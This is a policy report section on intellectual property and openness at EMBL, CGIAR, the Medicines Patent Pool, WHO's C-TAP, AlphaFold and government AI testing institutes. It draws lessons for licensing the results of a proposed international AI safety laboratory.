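The studies suggest that an AI laboratory would do less harm to research by patenting a training method and then publishing it than by restricting access to a dataset by contract. But the laboratory would probably have to rely on secrecy and contracts to protect its model weights and unpublished test questions, which is closer to what Celera did. Patents may also do more harm in AI than in genome research, because the main users of a safety method would be large companies, and patent holders have much more reason to sue them than university biologists.

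### How EMBL combines open data with licensing

The European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL) releases data freely and still earns money from inventions. European states founded it in 1974, and it has six sites, including its headquarters in Heidelberg. Its site near Cambridge, the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), runs large public databases of genes, proteins and other biological data.

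EMBL's founding agreement, in almost the same words as CERN's, requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Under EMBL's internal policy, *Open Science and Open Access* (2021), researchers should release articles, data, software, hardware designs and laboratory materials "without delay". The Director General can grant exceptions for reasons such as security or a business case. A researcher must obtain an exception before acting on it, and it typically has a time limit.

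EMBL revised the policy in July 2025 to make it easier for scientists to post their accepted papers under an open licence. Compliance seems high. EMBL reports that more than 90% of the papers its researchers led in recent years appeared first as preprints, and that nearly all recent papers give access to their data and code.

EMBL handles patents and licences through EMBLEM, a separate, wholly owned company. It founded EMBLEM in 1999, partly because commercial activity could have endangered EMBL's special status as an intergovernmental organisation. According to EMBL, EMBLEM operates under German law, pays German corporate tax and makes its own business decisions. A customer in a dispute over a licence therefore deals with an ordinary company rather than a body set up by treaty.

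EMBLEM is legally and financially separate from EMBL, but their staff work closely together. EMBLEM's employees attend internal seminars and retreats to look for inventions, and they teach new doctoral students about patents and public disclosure. For each invention, they ask how to get it to market fastest and how to make it available most broadly. They use the answers to decide whether to seek a patent and whether to offer one exclusive licence or several non-exclusive ones.

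EMBL's light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a living sample one thin layer at a time, are a good example. EMBL filed the first patent in 2002, but the early prototypes were hard for biologists to use. Another group at the laboratory made them more robust. So many scientists then asked for one that EMBL and EMBLEM set up a company, Luxendo, in September 2015. A venture fund linked to EMBL invested in it. Bruker, a large instrument maker, bought Luxendo about a year and a half later. Scientists could read about the technique throughout, but most needed a manufacturer before they could use it.

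EMBL's *Innovation and Translation* (2023) gives EMBLEM's results for 2015 to 2019:

- Its income was €50 million over the five years, and it rose from €8.3 million in 2015 to €12.2 million in 2019.
- It concluded 1,881 licence and collaboration agreements.
- Scientists reported 196 inventions, and EMBLEM filed 110 first patent applications. (The yearly figures for patents granted are identical to those for applications, so one of the two sets is probably a mistake.)
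- Patents cost €3.6 million, of which EMBLEM recovered €1.7 million.

The income includes research collaborations, services and consultancy as well as licence fees. EMBLEM returned over €40 million to EMBL in its first 20 years, an average of about €2 million a year. EMBL reserves this money for further collaborations between science and industry and, like CERN, does not return such income to its member states.

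EMBL's Internal Policy 43, which governs all its technology transfer, is available only on the laboratory's intranet, according to EMBLEM's *Inventors* page. Outsiders therefore can't see who holds legal title to an invention or what share of the revenue its inventor receives. There are also no public figures on how often the Director General allows a delay in publication for business reasons, so it is hard to judge how much the licensing reduces openness.

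Scientists all over the world deposit data in EMBL-EBI's databases, and EMBL-EBI generally adds no restrictions to those set by the data's owners. More than 20 large companies pay to subscribe to its Industry Programme, which gives them workshops, tutorials and contact with its staff, but no exclusive data.

Companies also pay for research whose results become public. In Open Targets, a partnership that began in 2014, drug companies and public laboratories jointly look for genes that new medicines could act on, and they have put much of their data on an open platform. The companies help choose the research questions, then compete when they develop drugs. AI companies might accept a similar arrangement for safety tests that all of them need.

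The databases probably create far more value than the licences. A 2015 survey of users put the benefit of EMBL-EBI's data and services to future research at £920 million a year. Such estimates depend heavily on what users say the service is worth to them, but this one is about a hundred times EMBLEM's income. If EMBL had charged for the data, it might have earned more but reduced the total benefit.

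### AlphaFold's data, code and weights

EMBL-EBI also hosts predictions from Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists used to need months or years of laboratory work to determine one shape. The *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million predictions under a CC BY licence, so anyone can use them, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. Google DeepMind keeps the copyright in the predictions it supplied, so EMBL-EBI does not own most of the database.

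Google DeepMind has changed the terms for the model itself several times. It first released AlphaFold 2's weights for non-commercial use only, as an old copy of the instructions hosted by Galaxy shows, and later allowed commercial use. When it published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it released neither the code nor the weights, and more than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*. It released both for academic use that November.

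Google DeepMind has since put AlphaFold 3's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, an open-source licence that permits commercial use, according to the software notes in its *AlphaFold 3*. The weights are still restricted. The table's information on AlphaFold 2 comes from NVIDIA's *deepmind / alphafold2* page.

| What a user wants | Terms in 2026 | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions in the database | CC BY 4.0 | Yes |
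| AlphaFold 2 code | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| AlphaFold 2 weights | CC BY 4.0 | Yes |
| AlphaFold 3 code | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| AlphaFold 3 weights | Google's own terms, on request and at its discretion | No |
| Predictions made with AlphaFold 3's weights | Google's own terms, which users must pass on | No |

The open code for AlphaFold 3 is of limited use to a company because it only runs a trained model. The company would have to write its own training software and pay to train its own weights. The terms also forbid anyone to train a similar model on AlphaFold 3's predictions.

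Google DeepMind also has a partial answer to the problem of leaked weights. According to its *AlphaFold 3* request form, each copy of the weights contains an identifier linked to the person who asked for it, and users may share the file only within their own organisation. If a copy appeared on a public website, Google could find out who had originally received it, but would have no contract with the people who downloaded it there.

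Non-commercial terms can cause trouble for public laboratories that work with industry. *The AI Tools Speeding Up Drug Discovery Come With Risky Fine Print* (2026), by the US law firm Foley Hoag, gives the example of a biotech company sponsoring a university team's research. If the sponsor gets rights to the results, the project may no longer count as non-commercial, even though a professor runs it. EMBL has joint projects with the drug company GSK, and its scientists would have to check whether those projects count as non-commercial before using AlphaFold 3 in them.

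AlphaFold also depended on open data. DeepMind trained it on protein structures that scientists had deposited in the public Protein Data Bank over decades, and AlphaFold 3 searches several public databases when it makes a prediction, including one run by EMBL-EBI. Google DeepMind gave a great deal back to the public by choice, since those databases allow commercial use and do not require companies to share what they build.

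The company has since become less generous with its best models, probably for commercial reasons. It developed AlphaFold 3 with Isomorphic Labs, a drug design company that also belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs claimed that its newer system, which only it and its partners can use, was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test. In November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and named the UK Sovereign AI Fund among its existing investors. The British government may therefore profit from the private system as a shareholder, whereas the open database gives it no advantage over other countries.

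More than two years after AlphaFold 3 appeared, EMBL-EBI's database still relies on AlphaFold 2. The virus predictions it added in September 2026 came from that model and a variant of it. Meanwhile, Google DeepMind has moved most of the original AlphaFold researchers to other work, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. EMBL-EBI can keep the existing predictions online whatever the company does, because nobody can revoke a CC BY licence from users who follow its terms. But the licence doesn't give EMBL-EBI any right to the next model. An AI safety laboratory should ask for access to later versions before it starts hosting a company's data or tools, while the company still wants its help.

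## Affordable licensing at CGIAR and the Medicines Patent Pool

EMBL-EBI did not pay for AlphaFold, so it can only ask Google DeepMind for the next model. A body that pays for research can set the terms in advance. CGIAR, an international partnership of agricultural research centres, pays for its own research and has rules on who may use the results. The Medicines Patent Pool is a licensing body that does no research. It asks drug companies to let other manufacturers make cheap versions of their medicines.

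Both use tiered licensing, as CERN's draft price list for the Web did, to help poor countries without giving up all commercial income.

Governments, development agencies and foundations fund CGIAR, which dates from 1971. Its centres breed crops such as wheat, rice and maize, mainly for small farmers in developing countries, and for decades they gave new varieties away. By the 1990s companies were patenting more of the technology that plant breeders needed, and CGIAR's advisers disagreed about how to respond. *When Public Goods Go Private* (2024), a history of the debate, describes one camp that wanted the centres to use intellectual property widely, another that wanted them to adapt to it cautiously, and a third that wanted them to oppose it. The cautious camp largely won, and CGIAR adopted common rules on intellectual property in 2012.

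### When a CGIAR centre may grant exclusive rights

In its *Principles on the Management of Intellectual Assets*, CGIAR (2012) calls its results "international public goods" and requires its centres to share them promptly and broadly. A centre should apply for a patent only if it needs one to improve the invention or to bring more benefit to the people CGIAR serves, above all poor farmers. It can charge reasonable fees as long as they do not distract it from serving them.

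A centre can also give one company the exclusive right to sell a product, on four conditions:

- The exclusivity is necessary to improve the product further or to increase its benefit to the people CGIAR serves.
- It is as limited as possible in duration, territory or field of use.
- Public-sector organisations in every country can still use the product for non-commercial research that serves CGIAR's aims.
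- The product remains available in every country during a declared food emergency that threatens many lives.

The last two conditions are exemptions from the exclusivity. "Available" means free or at a reasonable cost. A centre can drop an exemption only if it gives reasons that CGIAR's central office finds compelling.

Developing countries have no separate exemption. A public institute in Kenya has the same research rights as one in the Netherlands, and a Kenyan seed company has no special right to sell the product. Developing countries depend mostly on the first condition, which requires the centre to show that exclusivity will help their farmers.

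CGIAR, like CERN, allows exclusivity because a company may otherwise refuse to invest in finishing the product. CGIAR's centres usually stop work before a variety is ready for sale. A seed company then has to show that the variety is distinct, uniform and stable, register it, and produce enough seed.

### A wheat variety in Australia

The International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT), a CGIAR centre based in Mexico, began distributing a high-yielding wheat called Borlaug 100 in 2012. It had bred the wheat for growing conditions found in parts of India, Pakistan, Egypt and Mexico. An Australian company then asked to sell it. In its report on the centres' agreements in 2018, CGIAR (2019) describes the deal in enough detail to test it against the four conditions:

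| Condition | Terms for Borlaug 100 | Does the deal meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for improvement or greater benefit | The company sells the wheat in Australia and pays CIMMYT part of the revenue | Debatable |
| As limited as possible | Exclusive commercial rights in Australia only | Yes on territory; the report does not state the duration |
| Open to public research | Others in Australia can use it for non-commercial research, breeding and training | Yes |
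| Open in food emergencies | CIMMYT keeps the right to use it in emergencies | Yes |

It is debatable whether the deal met the first condition, because Australian wheat growers are not the poor farmers CGIAR exists to serve. CIMMYT argued that the deal would help poor farmers indirectly, because it would bring in money from a rich country for research that helps poor countries, and the company would supply data on how the wheat performed. That is a good argument for charging a fee, but it doesn't show that the deal had to be exclusive.

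CGIAR's reviewers accepted the deal, which seems reasonable because poor farmers lost nothing by it. CIMMYT was already distributing the wheat in at least 80 countries and could still license it commercially anywhere outside Australia. In practice, the reviewers seem to ask whether exclusivity harms the intended users, which is an easier test to pass than whether exclusivity is necessary.

CIMMYT also had to consider the countries that had supplied the seeds it used to breed the wheat. Under the standard contract of the plant genetic resources treaty, a company must pay into an international fund if it sells a new variety and stops others from using that variety for research and breeding. Australian plant variety protection, a right similar to a patent, lets other breeders use the variety, so the company would have owed nothing. CIMMYT's contract requires the company to make yearly payments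 to the fund anyway.

The company was Rebel Seeds, which CIMMYT's *Rebel Seeds’ Borlaug gets Hard wheat classification* calls Australia's smallest seed company. The wheat has since qualified for a higher grade in Queensland and northern New South Wales, so growers there get better prices. CIMMYT's royalty rate is not public.

### Exclusive licences in poor countries

Few of CGIAR's deals are with rich countries. Of the 73 exclusive agreements that its centres reported for 2018, 66 covered maize hybrids for sub-Saharan Africa. CGIAR (2025) reports another 41 agreements for 2024, of which CIMMYT made 40. These licences covered 35 maize hybrids and went to 31 private and six public organisations, mostly in Africa. Each lasts five years, can be renewed and applies only in certain countries.

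CIMMYT forbids its licensees to claim intellectual property in the hybrids. The licensees probably do not need such rights, because a company produces hybrid seed by crossing particular parent plants, and a rival without those parents cannot easily make the same seed. Farmers who replant their harvest also get a less uniform and usually smaller crop the next year. CIMMYT can therefore grant exclusive rights largely by controlling who receives the parent plants. An AI laboratory could control its model weights in much the same way, though a thief could copy weights far more easily than plants.

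The International Rice Research Institute (IRRI), another CGIAR centre, gave SL Agritech six years of exclusive rights to two hybrid rice varieties in the Philippines in return for a promise to meet sales targets, according to IRRI (2019). IRRI shares the royalties with the Philippine Rice Research Institute and the international fund. Seed sales rose from about 16 tonnes in 2020 to 310 tonnes in 2023, then fell to 246 tonnes in 2024. This suggests that the company invested in the varieties, but nobody knows how much several competing companies would have sold.

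CGIAR's report gives the royalty due for 2024 as "USD 209.945", which could mean about $210 or about $210,000. The larger figure is more likely, though it would still be a small sum for a research institute. Another Philippine company owed IRRI $37.34 after selling 120 kilograms of hybrid rice seed, and at that rate 246 tonnes would bring in about $77,000.

CGIAR's centres also use patents for tiered licensing. The International Crops Research Institute for the Semi-Arid Tropics (ICRISAT) found a way to make plants male-sterile, which helps breeders produce hybrids. It planned to give public research organisations free licences and to charge companies, with conditions on the price and quality of their seed. No company would get exclusive rights. ICRISAT also hoped to trade access to its patent for access to companies' technology.

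Such patents are rare. *When Public Goods Go Private* counts 52 patent filings by all the centres between 2012 and 2021, many of them for the same few inventions, and finds that licensing produced no significant revenue. It also finds that patents did not substantially change what the centres studied, as opponents had feared they would. The centres used exclusive agreements much more often, especially after 2016. CGIAR reported just 22 of them in its first five years under the 2012 rules, according to the Food & Business Knowledge Platform's *Reconciling private rights and public goods*.

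### Other companies' technology and the yearly report

CGIAR can set conditions for its own results but must negotiate to use technology that others own. In 2024, its tropical agriculture institute in Nigeria got a licence from the American company Pairwise to edit the genes of crops such as yam and banana. The licence covers only certain countries in East and West Africa. A CGIAR centre may accept such limits if it knows of no equivalent technology on better terms, the products will serve CGIAR's aims where they are available, and it does its best to keep the technology out of other products. An AI laboratory could use the same test when it uses an AI company's background intellectual property.

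Each year, every CGIAR centre must list and justify each of its exclusive agreements, restricted technologies and patent applications. The central office examines the list, passes it to a small group of intellectual property experts, and then publishes a summary. A centre can keep its agreements confidential, but it cannot sign a confidentiality clause that would prevent it from justifying them or block an audit.

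The reviewers found all 73 exclusive agreements acceptable in 2018 and all 41 in 2024. The centres may drop weak proposals before signing them, or the review may be lenient. In the latest round, the expert group had only two members, one from the Gates Foundation and one from an Australian government agency, both of which help fund CGIAR. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because they don't see the contracts. The totals are also unreliable. CGIAR counts 311 exclusive agreements from 2017 to 2024, while *When Public Goods Go Private* counts 273 from 2017 to 2021. Adding just the 41 agreements from 2024 to the second figure gives 314, which already exceeds CGIAR's total.

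The reviewers have suggested that licences should require companies to report what happens to the products. CGIAR can impose this requirement because a company that wants exclusive rights has a reason to accept it, whereas CERN could not make such reports compulsory in its open hardware licence.

### How the Medicines Patent Pool licenses a drug

A drug company with a patent on an HIV medicine can charge high prices in rich countries but earns little in the poorest ones, where few patients or governments can pay. It may therefore agree to let generic manufacturers, which make copies of existing drugs, supply those countries. Negotiating with each manufacturer separately would be slow. In 2010 Unitaid, an international health fund, set up the Medicines Patent Pool in Geneva to negotiate on behalf of public health and offer the same terms to many manufacturers.

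A patent holder first lets the Pool license its drug in certain countries. The Pool then sublicenses it to manufacturers, which must meet quality standards, keep to the agreed countries and pay any royalty. The patent holder still owns the patent and can keep selling its own version. The manufacturers compete with one another, which should lower the price.

On 31 March 2014, ViiV Healthcare, which owns the patents on the HIV drug dolutegravir, signed the original agreement to license it for adults, according to the Medicines Patent Pool's *Fourth Amended and Restated Sublicence Agreement* (2025). Manufacturers could eventually supply the drug to adults in all low-income and lower-middle-income countries and throughout sub-Saharan Africa. For children, the licences also covered upper-middle-income countries, as Devex's *How voluntary licensing agreements are transforming HIV care* explains.

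Countries with similar incomes could therefore have very different rights. The law professor Brook Baker mentions Botswana and Brazil as early users of dolutegravir. Both are upper-middle-income countries, but the adult licence covered Botswana, because it is in sub-Saharan Africa, and excluded Brazil. The patent holder has the most to lose in countries like Brazil, which have many patients and a government that can pay, so these are the hardest countries for the Pool to get included in a licence.

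The Pool can sometimes add countries to a licence later. In November 2020 ViiV agreed to a further licence for dolutegravir covering Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Malaysia. It had already lowered its own price in some upper-middle-income countries at the end of 2019, according to ViiV Healthcare's *Evolving our approach to access in Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Malaysia*. Belarus's health minister expected competition between generic manufacturers to make the drug more affordable (quoted in Medicines Patent Pool, 2020). The first deliveries reached Azerbaijan and Belarus by September 2021 (Medicines Patent Pool, 2021). By 2024 more than 85% of people on HIV treatment in Kazakhstan were taking dolutegravir, according to a statement published by the Medicines Patent Pool (2024).

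### Countries and royalties in Pfizer's COVID-19 licence

Pfizer's licence for the COVID-19 treatment Paxlovid, signed in November 2021, shows how the Pool's royalty tiers work. It covered all low-income and lower-middle-income countries and some upper-middle-income ones, but not Brazil or Argentina. The 95 countries covered had about 53% of the world's population. In March 2022, the Pool announced agreements with 35 manufacturers in 12 countries.

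The royalty depends on the country's income and on who buys the drug:

| Buyer | During the global health emergency | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Any buyer in a low-income country | 0% | 0% |
| Public buyer in another covered country | 0% | 5% of sales |
| Private buyer in another covered country | 0% | 10% of sales |

After the World Health Organization ended the emergency in May 2023, a manufacturer that sold $2 million of the drug to Uganda, a low-income country, would owe Pfizer nothing. It would owe $100,000 if it sold the same amount to the government of Ghana, a lower-middle-income country, and $200,000 if it sold that amount to private pharmacies there. Pfizer could still charge its own prices in the United States, Europe and Brazil.

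Pfizer's licence had little effect because demand had fallen by the time WHO approved the first generic version for international purchase. That approval came in December 2022, more than a year after Pfizer signed. Even when the owner cooperates, manufacturers need time to develop a product, test it and get it approved.

### How much the Pool's licences have helped

The Pool's partners point to the widespread use of dolutegravir. In the countries the licences cover, over 90% of people on HIV treatment were taking the drug by 2023, and 15 generic manufacturers could produce it, according to the trade publication Pharmaceutical Manufacturer. WHO's recommendation of the drug as a first choice also contributed, as did a price of about $75 a year for a combination pill containing it, which a group of funders and governments negotiated in 2017.

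A more useful estimate would compare outcomes with and without the licences. A 2017 projection did this for the Pool's HIV drugs by forecasting prices and use in both cases, and estimated savings of about $2.3 billion by 2028. The researchers, some of whom worked for the Pool, had to guess how quickly generic drugs would have appeared without the licences.

Economists outside the Pool have studied its effect using actual purchases rather than forecasts. Lucy Xiaolu Wang measured how the share of generic drugs in a country's purchases changed after the Pool licensed a drug for that country, compared with drugs and countries that the Pool did not cover. She found that the Pool increased the generic share by about seven percentage points. The comparison could be misleading if the Pool chose drugs that were about to become cheaper anyway.

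Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman found that manufacturers took out many more licences once a drug entered the Pool, but that the effect on sales was much smaller. They attribute the gap to the Pool's practice of bundling countries into a single licence. A manufacturer that receives a licence for 90 countries may want to sell in only ten of them. The number of licences is therefore a poor measure of how many people get the drug. An AI laboratory should be equally careful about using licence counts to measure how widely its safety tools are used.

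### Why few companies joined the COVID-19 pool

WHO and Costa Rica launched the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP) in May 2020. They asked the owners of vaccines, drugs and tests to voluntarily share their patents, data and manufacturing know-how so that qualified manufacturers anywhere could use them. The Medicines Patent Pool was to help with the licences.

C-TAP waited 18 months for the first one. By August 2023 it had obtained six:

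- In November 2021, Spain's national research council licensed a test for antibodies.
- In May 2022, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered 11 technologies under two licences. They included the stabilised spike protein, a component of several successful vaccines.
- In August 2023, Spain's research council added a vaccine prototype, the University of Chile added another antibody test, and the Taiwanese company Medigen became the first to license a finished vaccine.

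Most of these owners were public institutions. Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, which made the main Western vaccines, did not contribute. Medigen joined after WHO had declared the emergency over.

Drug companies objected to C-TAP from the start. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, called the idea "nonsense" and dangerous. Companies argued that patents had given them a reason to invest, and that the real shortages were of factories, ingredients and trained staff. Critics, including health campaigners, blamed governments. The United States, Britain and Germany did not back C-TAP at its launch, and rich countries had spent billions on vaccines without requiring the companies to share them. Critics also said WHO gave the pool too little money and staff.

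The companies were partly right about patents. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic, but this did not lead to many copies. In South Africa, Afrigen set out to reproduce the vaccine from public information without Moderna's help, and had made only laboratory quantities by early 2022. But C-TAP had asked for know-how as well as patents, so this is also evidence that the companies were withholding what other manufacturers most needed.

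Pfizer and Merck both licensed COVID-19 drugs to the Medicines Patent Pool in late 2021, so they did not object to every form of pooling. The Medicines Patent Pool accepts licences that leave out the most profitable countries, while C-TAP wanted worldwide licences. An owner with a profitable market will usually share only the parts it can give up without losing much income. The drugs were also easier to share than vaccines, because a generic manufacturer can often copy a pill without much help, whereas a vaccine maker needs to learn a difficult process.

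### Setting conditions before paying

CGIAR does not need this kind of goodwill for its own inventions because its funding agreements incorporate the 2012 Principles, which a centre accepts when it takes the money. If the centre then invents a valuable wheat variety, it is already obliged to give public researchers access. A patent pool that seeks a licence after an invention has been made must offer the owner something in return, and the owner has less reason to compromise once the product succeeds.

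The US government had a similar opportunity with Moderna. In 2020 it committed about $2.5 billion to developing and buying the company's vaccine, which NIH scientists had helped design. The government could have made this money conditional on technology transfer to other manufacturers, but did not. Moderna might have refused the condition, but in early 2020 it had never brought a product to market and needed the money. Two years later, NIH could offer C-TAP only the technologies it controlled.

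A funder's power has limits because companies can refuse its money. Pfizer developed its COVID-19 vaccine without US government funding, although it sold doses to the government. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, replaced a detailed access policy with a shorter, looser one in 2018 after companies objected. Strict conditions can therefore leave a funder with fewer or weaker partners.

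An international AI laboratory could require its researchers and industrial partners to share safety methods for free with public institutions and companies in poor countries, while letting them charge everyone else. For the training method in the opening example, the laboratory should agree on these terms with them before the work begins, when nobody knows whether the method will be worth anything.

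The laboratory would have trouble copying the Medicines Patent Pool's country lists. Regulators and customs officials can see where a box of pills goes, but a company in California can use the laboratory's method to train one model and serve it over the internet to customers in both Kenya and Germany. A licence that is free in poor countries would be hard to apply to that model. The laboratory could instead set the fee by the developer's revenue, so that a start-up in Nairobi paid nothing and a large American company paid in full wherever its customers lived.

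## What AI institutes do now and what proposed AI laboratories plan

Several governments have set up institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. These institutes already have to decide what to publish, what to license and what to keep secret, so their practice is a useful check on proposals for a larger, joint laboratory. No group of states runs a joint laboratory for AI safety yet, so nobody knows whether companies would accept a fee based on their revenue.

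### Joint tests by government institutes

Institutes from nine countries and the European Union cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members changed the group's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and made the UK coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

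The network has no treaty or legal personality, so it can't own a patent or sign a licence. Each institute keeps the rights to what its staff make and publishes joint work on its own website.

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, they used three existing benchmarks covering school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge in several languages. Their experts met weekly and recorded choices that could change a score, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers. Anyone could download the model and the questions, so the institutes didn't need any company's permission and had few secrets to protect.

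Later tests involved more members. Singapore, Japan and the UK led one on how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists the other participants as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea. Singapore, Japan and the UK also led a test of AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. That test covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

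The United States is the only current member not listed as taking part in the language test, but it can read the report as easily as the nine members that did the work. Sharing results with a member that did not contribute probably matters little when a joint test takes a few months of staff time, but it would matter more in a laboratory that cost billions.

The members do not publish everything. In 2026 the Canadian institute argued for maximum transparency about how evaluators test models, and for "selective disclosure". It would withhold datasets on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and insights into how to bypass a model's safeguards. UK AISI gives two non-commercial reasons for withholding them: other people could misuse them, and future models could train on the questions.

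The American institute has also started to develop tests with a company. In October 2026 Scale AI published results from DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale has tried it on about 30 leading models, which were generally about 50% accurate. It keeps the data out of circulation, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. (CAISSI is the American institute's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

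The two partners work under a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract between US federal laboratories and companies. US law forbids the laboratory to disclose trade secrets that it receives from its partner. The laboratory can also withhold joint results for up to five years if they would have been trade secrets had they come from the company. The company normally gets an option on an exclusive licence to inventions that government staff make in the project, within an agreed field of use. The government can use those inventions free of charge. These terms favour the partner more than CERN's do, because CERN prefers non-exclusive licences. They also provide nothing for other members of the network. If Japan's institute wanted the DualChem questions, it would presumably have to ask Scale as well as the US government.

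### Software, grants and confidentiality at the UK institute

In 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, the software it uses to test AI models, under the MIT licence. The licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code as long as they keep the copyright notice, so a company can build Inspect into a commercial product and keep its improvements private. Singapore's equivalent, Moonshot, has the Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive but also expressly licenses any patents that contributors hold on the code.

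British taxpayers receive no income from Inspect, but the institute benefits in other ways. Outsiders write new tests for the software, and results from companies that use it are easier to compare with the institute's own. Inspect is only the tool that runs a test, so the institute can publish it and still keep its most sensitive questions secret.

The institute also funds outside research. It ran its first grant scheme, on how society can withstand the risks of AI, with UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. Under UKRI's standard conditions, the organisation that produces the results owns them and is responsible for getting them used. If a university in Leeds invented the training method from the opening example under those conditions, it would own the method and could license it to anyone.

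Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Canada's institute have since joined a second British scheme, the Alignment Project, as partners. Governments and companies can therefore jointly fund safety research already, without creating an organisation to own the results.

Confidentiality matters most when the institute tests a model before its release. The institute has no legal power to demand access, so it depends on companies' consent. The government has published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these are broad statements of intent without legal force, and the detailed testing terms are not public. The institute has said it keeps details of its test methods confidential so that developers can't prepare for the tests. It publishes only part of its results and leaves out proprietary and security-sensitive information.

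British freedom of information law gives companies some further protection by exempting information that a public body received in confidence. It can also exempt trade secrets. An intergovernmental laboratory would not normally be subject to such national laws, so its founding agreement would have to state what outsiders may see.

An agreement with one institute does not cover the other members of the network. The British and American institutes jointly tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, but each had its own arrangements with the companies. A joint laboratory could sign one agreement for all its members, which would save time if companies trusted its seconded staff.

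Even if a company consents, its government may block an institute's access to its models. On 11 October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block on American companies giving the UK institute early access to their models, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. An international laboratory that depended on American models could face a similar block, whatever the terms of its contracts.

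### Joint bodies that governments announced in 2026

The World AI Cooperation Organisation is one of two larger AI bodies that governments announced in 2026. On 16 July, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and Serbia, signed an agreement to create it. China says the organisation will promote international cooperation and global governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). It has a treaty and a headquarters in Shanghai, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Its stated purpose is broader than research, and it is not a laboratory like CERN or ITER.

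France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December with the European Commission's support. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes a non-profit laboratory that will study AI models of the physical world, learning methods, simulation and tools for science. Safety is not its main subject. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

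The French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chip maker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group, have committed €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The seven states are considering contributing 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models. This equals about 11,400 processors running day and night.

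The states plan to form a public consortium that will hold shares in the laboratory. The laboratory will be a company that hires its own researchers and chooses its own projects. If it also owns its results, the states will control them only indirectly, through the consortium. The founders want both open science and new companies based on the results, but the launch communiqué does not set licences for results, models or weights, according to Libnanews. The founders should settle the licences before the private partners decide what their €800 million entitles them to.

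In October 2026, CERN also signed a statement of intent with the French company Mistral to build Flare, an AI model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions. According to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, CERN's head of information technology said the work would develop capabilities that could "serve the whole physics community and be shared". CERN's usual rule is that whoever generates a result should own it, but this does not settle who would own weights that Mistral's engineers trained on CERN's data. The partners have announced no budget or timetable, so they still have time to decide who would own the weights.

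### What the proposals say about ownership

Proposals for international AI laboratories are more specific about membership and computing power than about intellectual property. Ho and colleagues discuss it only in a footnote on their AI Safety Project. They propose publicising safety-relevant insights for international use. Other innovations with commercial value could be "collectively owned by or affordably licensed to member states", to encourage many states to join.

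The footnote leaves most of the difficult decisions to the founders. It doesn't define "affordably", explain who would decide whether an insight was relevant to safety, or specify whether a state could pass its licence on to its companies. A licence that only governments could use would have little commercial value. The footnote cites CERN as an example, but CERN neither shares ownership of its technology with its member states nor gives their companies a discount. ITER and ESA would have been better precedents.

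*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious plan, in which "AI bridge powers" would build advanced models together, partly so that no foreign supplier could cut them off. These are countries that have strong researchers and some computing power but cannot on their own keep up with the United States and China.

The blueprint describes two ways to share the benefits. In some cases, licensing rights "would be shared by all members", and in others licences would reflect how much each member contributed in money, equipment, data or staff. Suppose one state pays 30% of the costs and another pays 2%. Under equal rights, companies in both states could use a jointly built model on the same terms, which would favour the state that paid 2%. Under contribution-based rights, the state that paid 30% might get 30% of the computing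 time reserved for members, or 30% of the licence income.

Contribution-based rights suit things that the members can divide, such as computing time, but not knowledge, such as a training method. If the laboratory mainly produces knowledge, the members will probably have to share it equally and use contributions to divide income, computing time or votes.

Abecassis and colleagues also insist that any agreement protect members' existing intellectual property and cover industrial secrets they develop together. They point out that leading AI companies rely mainly on trade secrets and avoid patents. But they leave the most important choice to the founding members, who would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally, release them openly or combine these options. The blueprint has no separate rule for safety results. They suggest sharing research findings regularly "among members",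 which is much narrower than publishing them.

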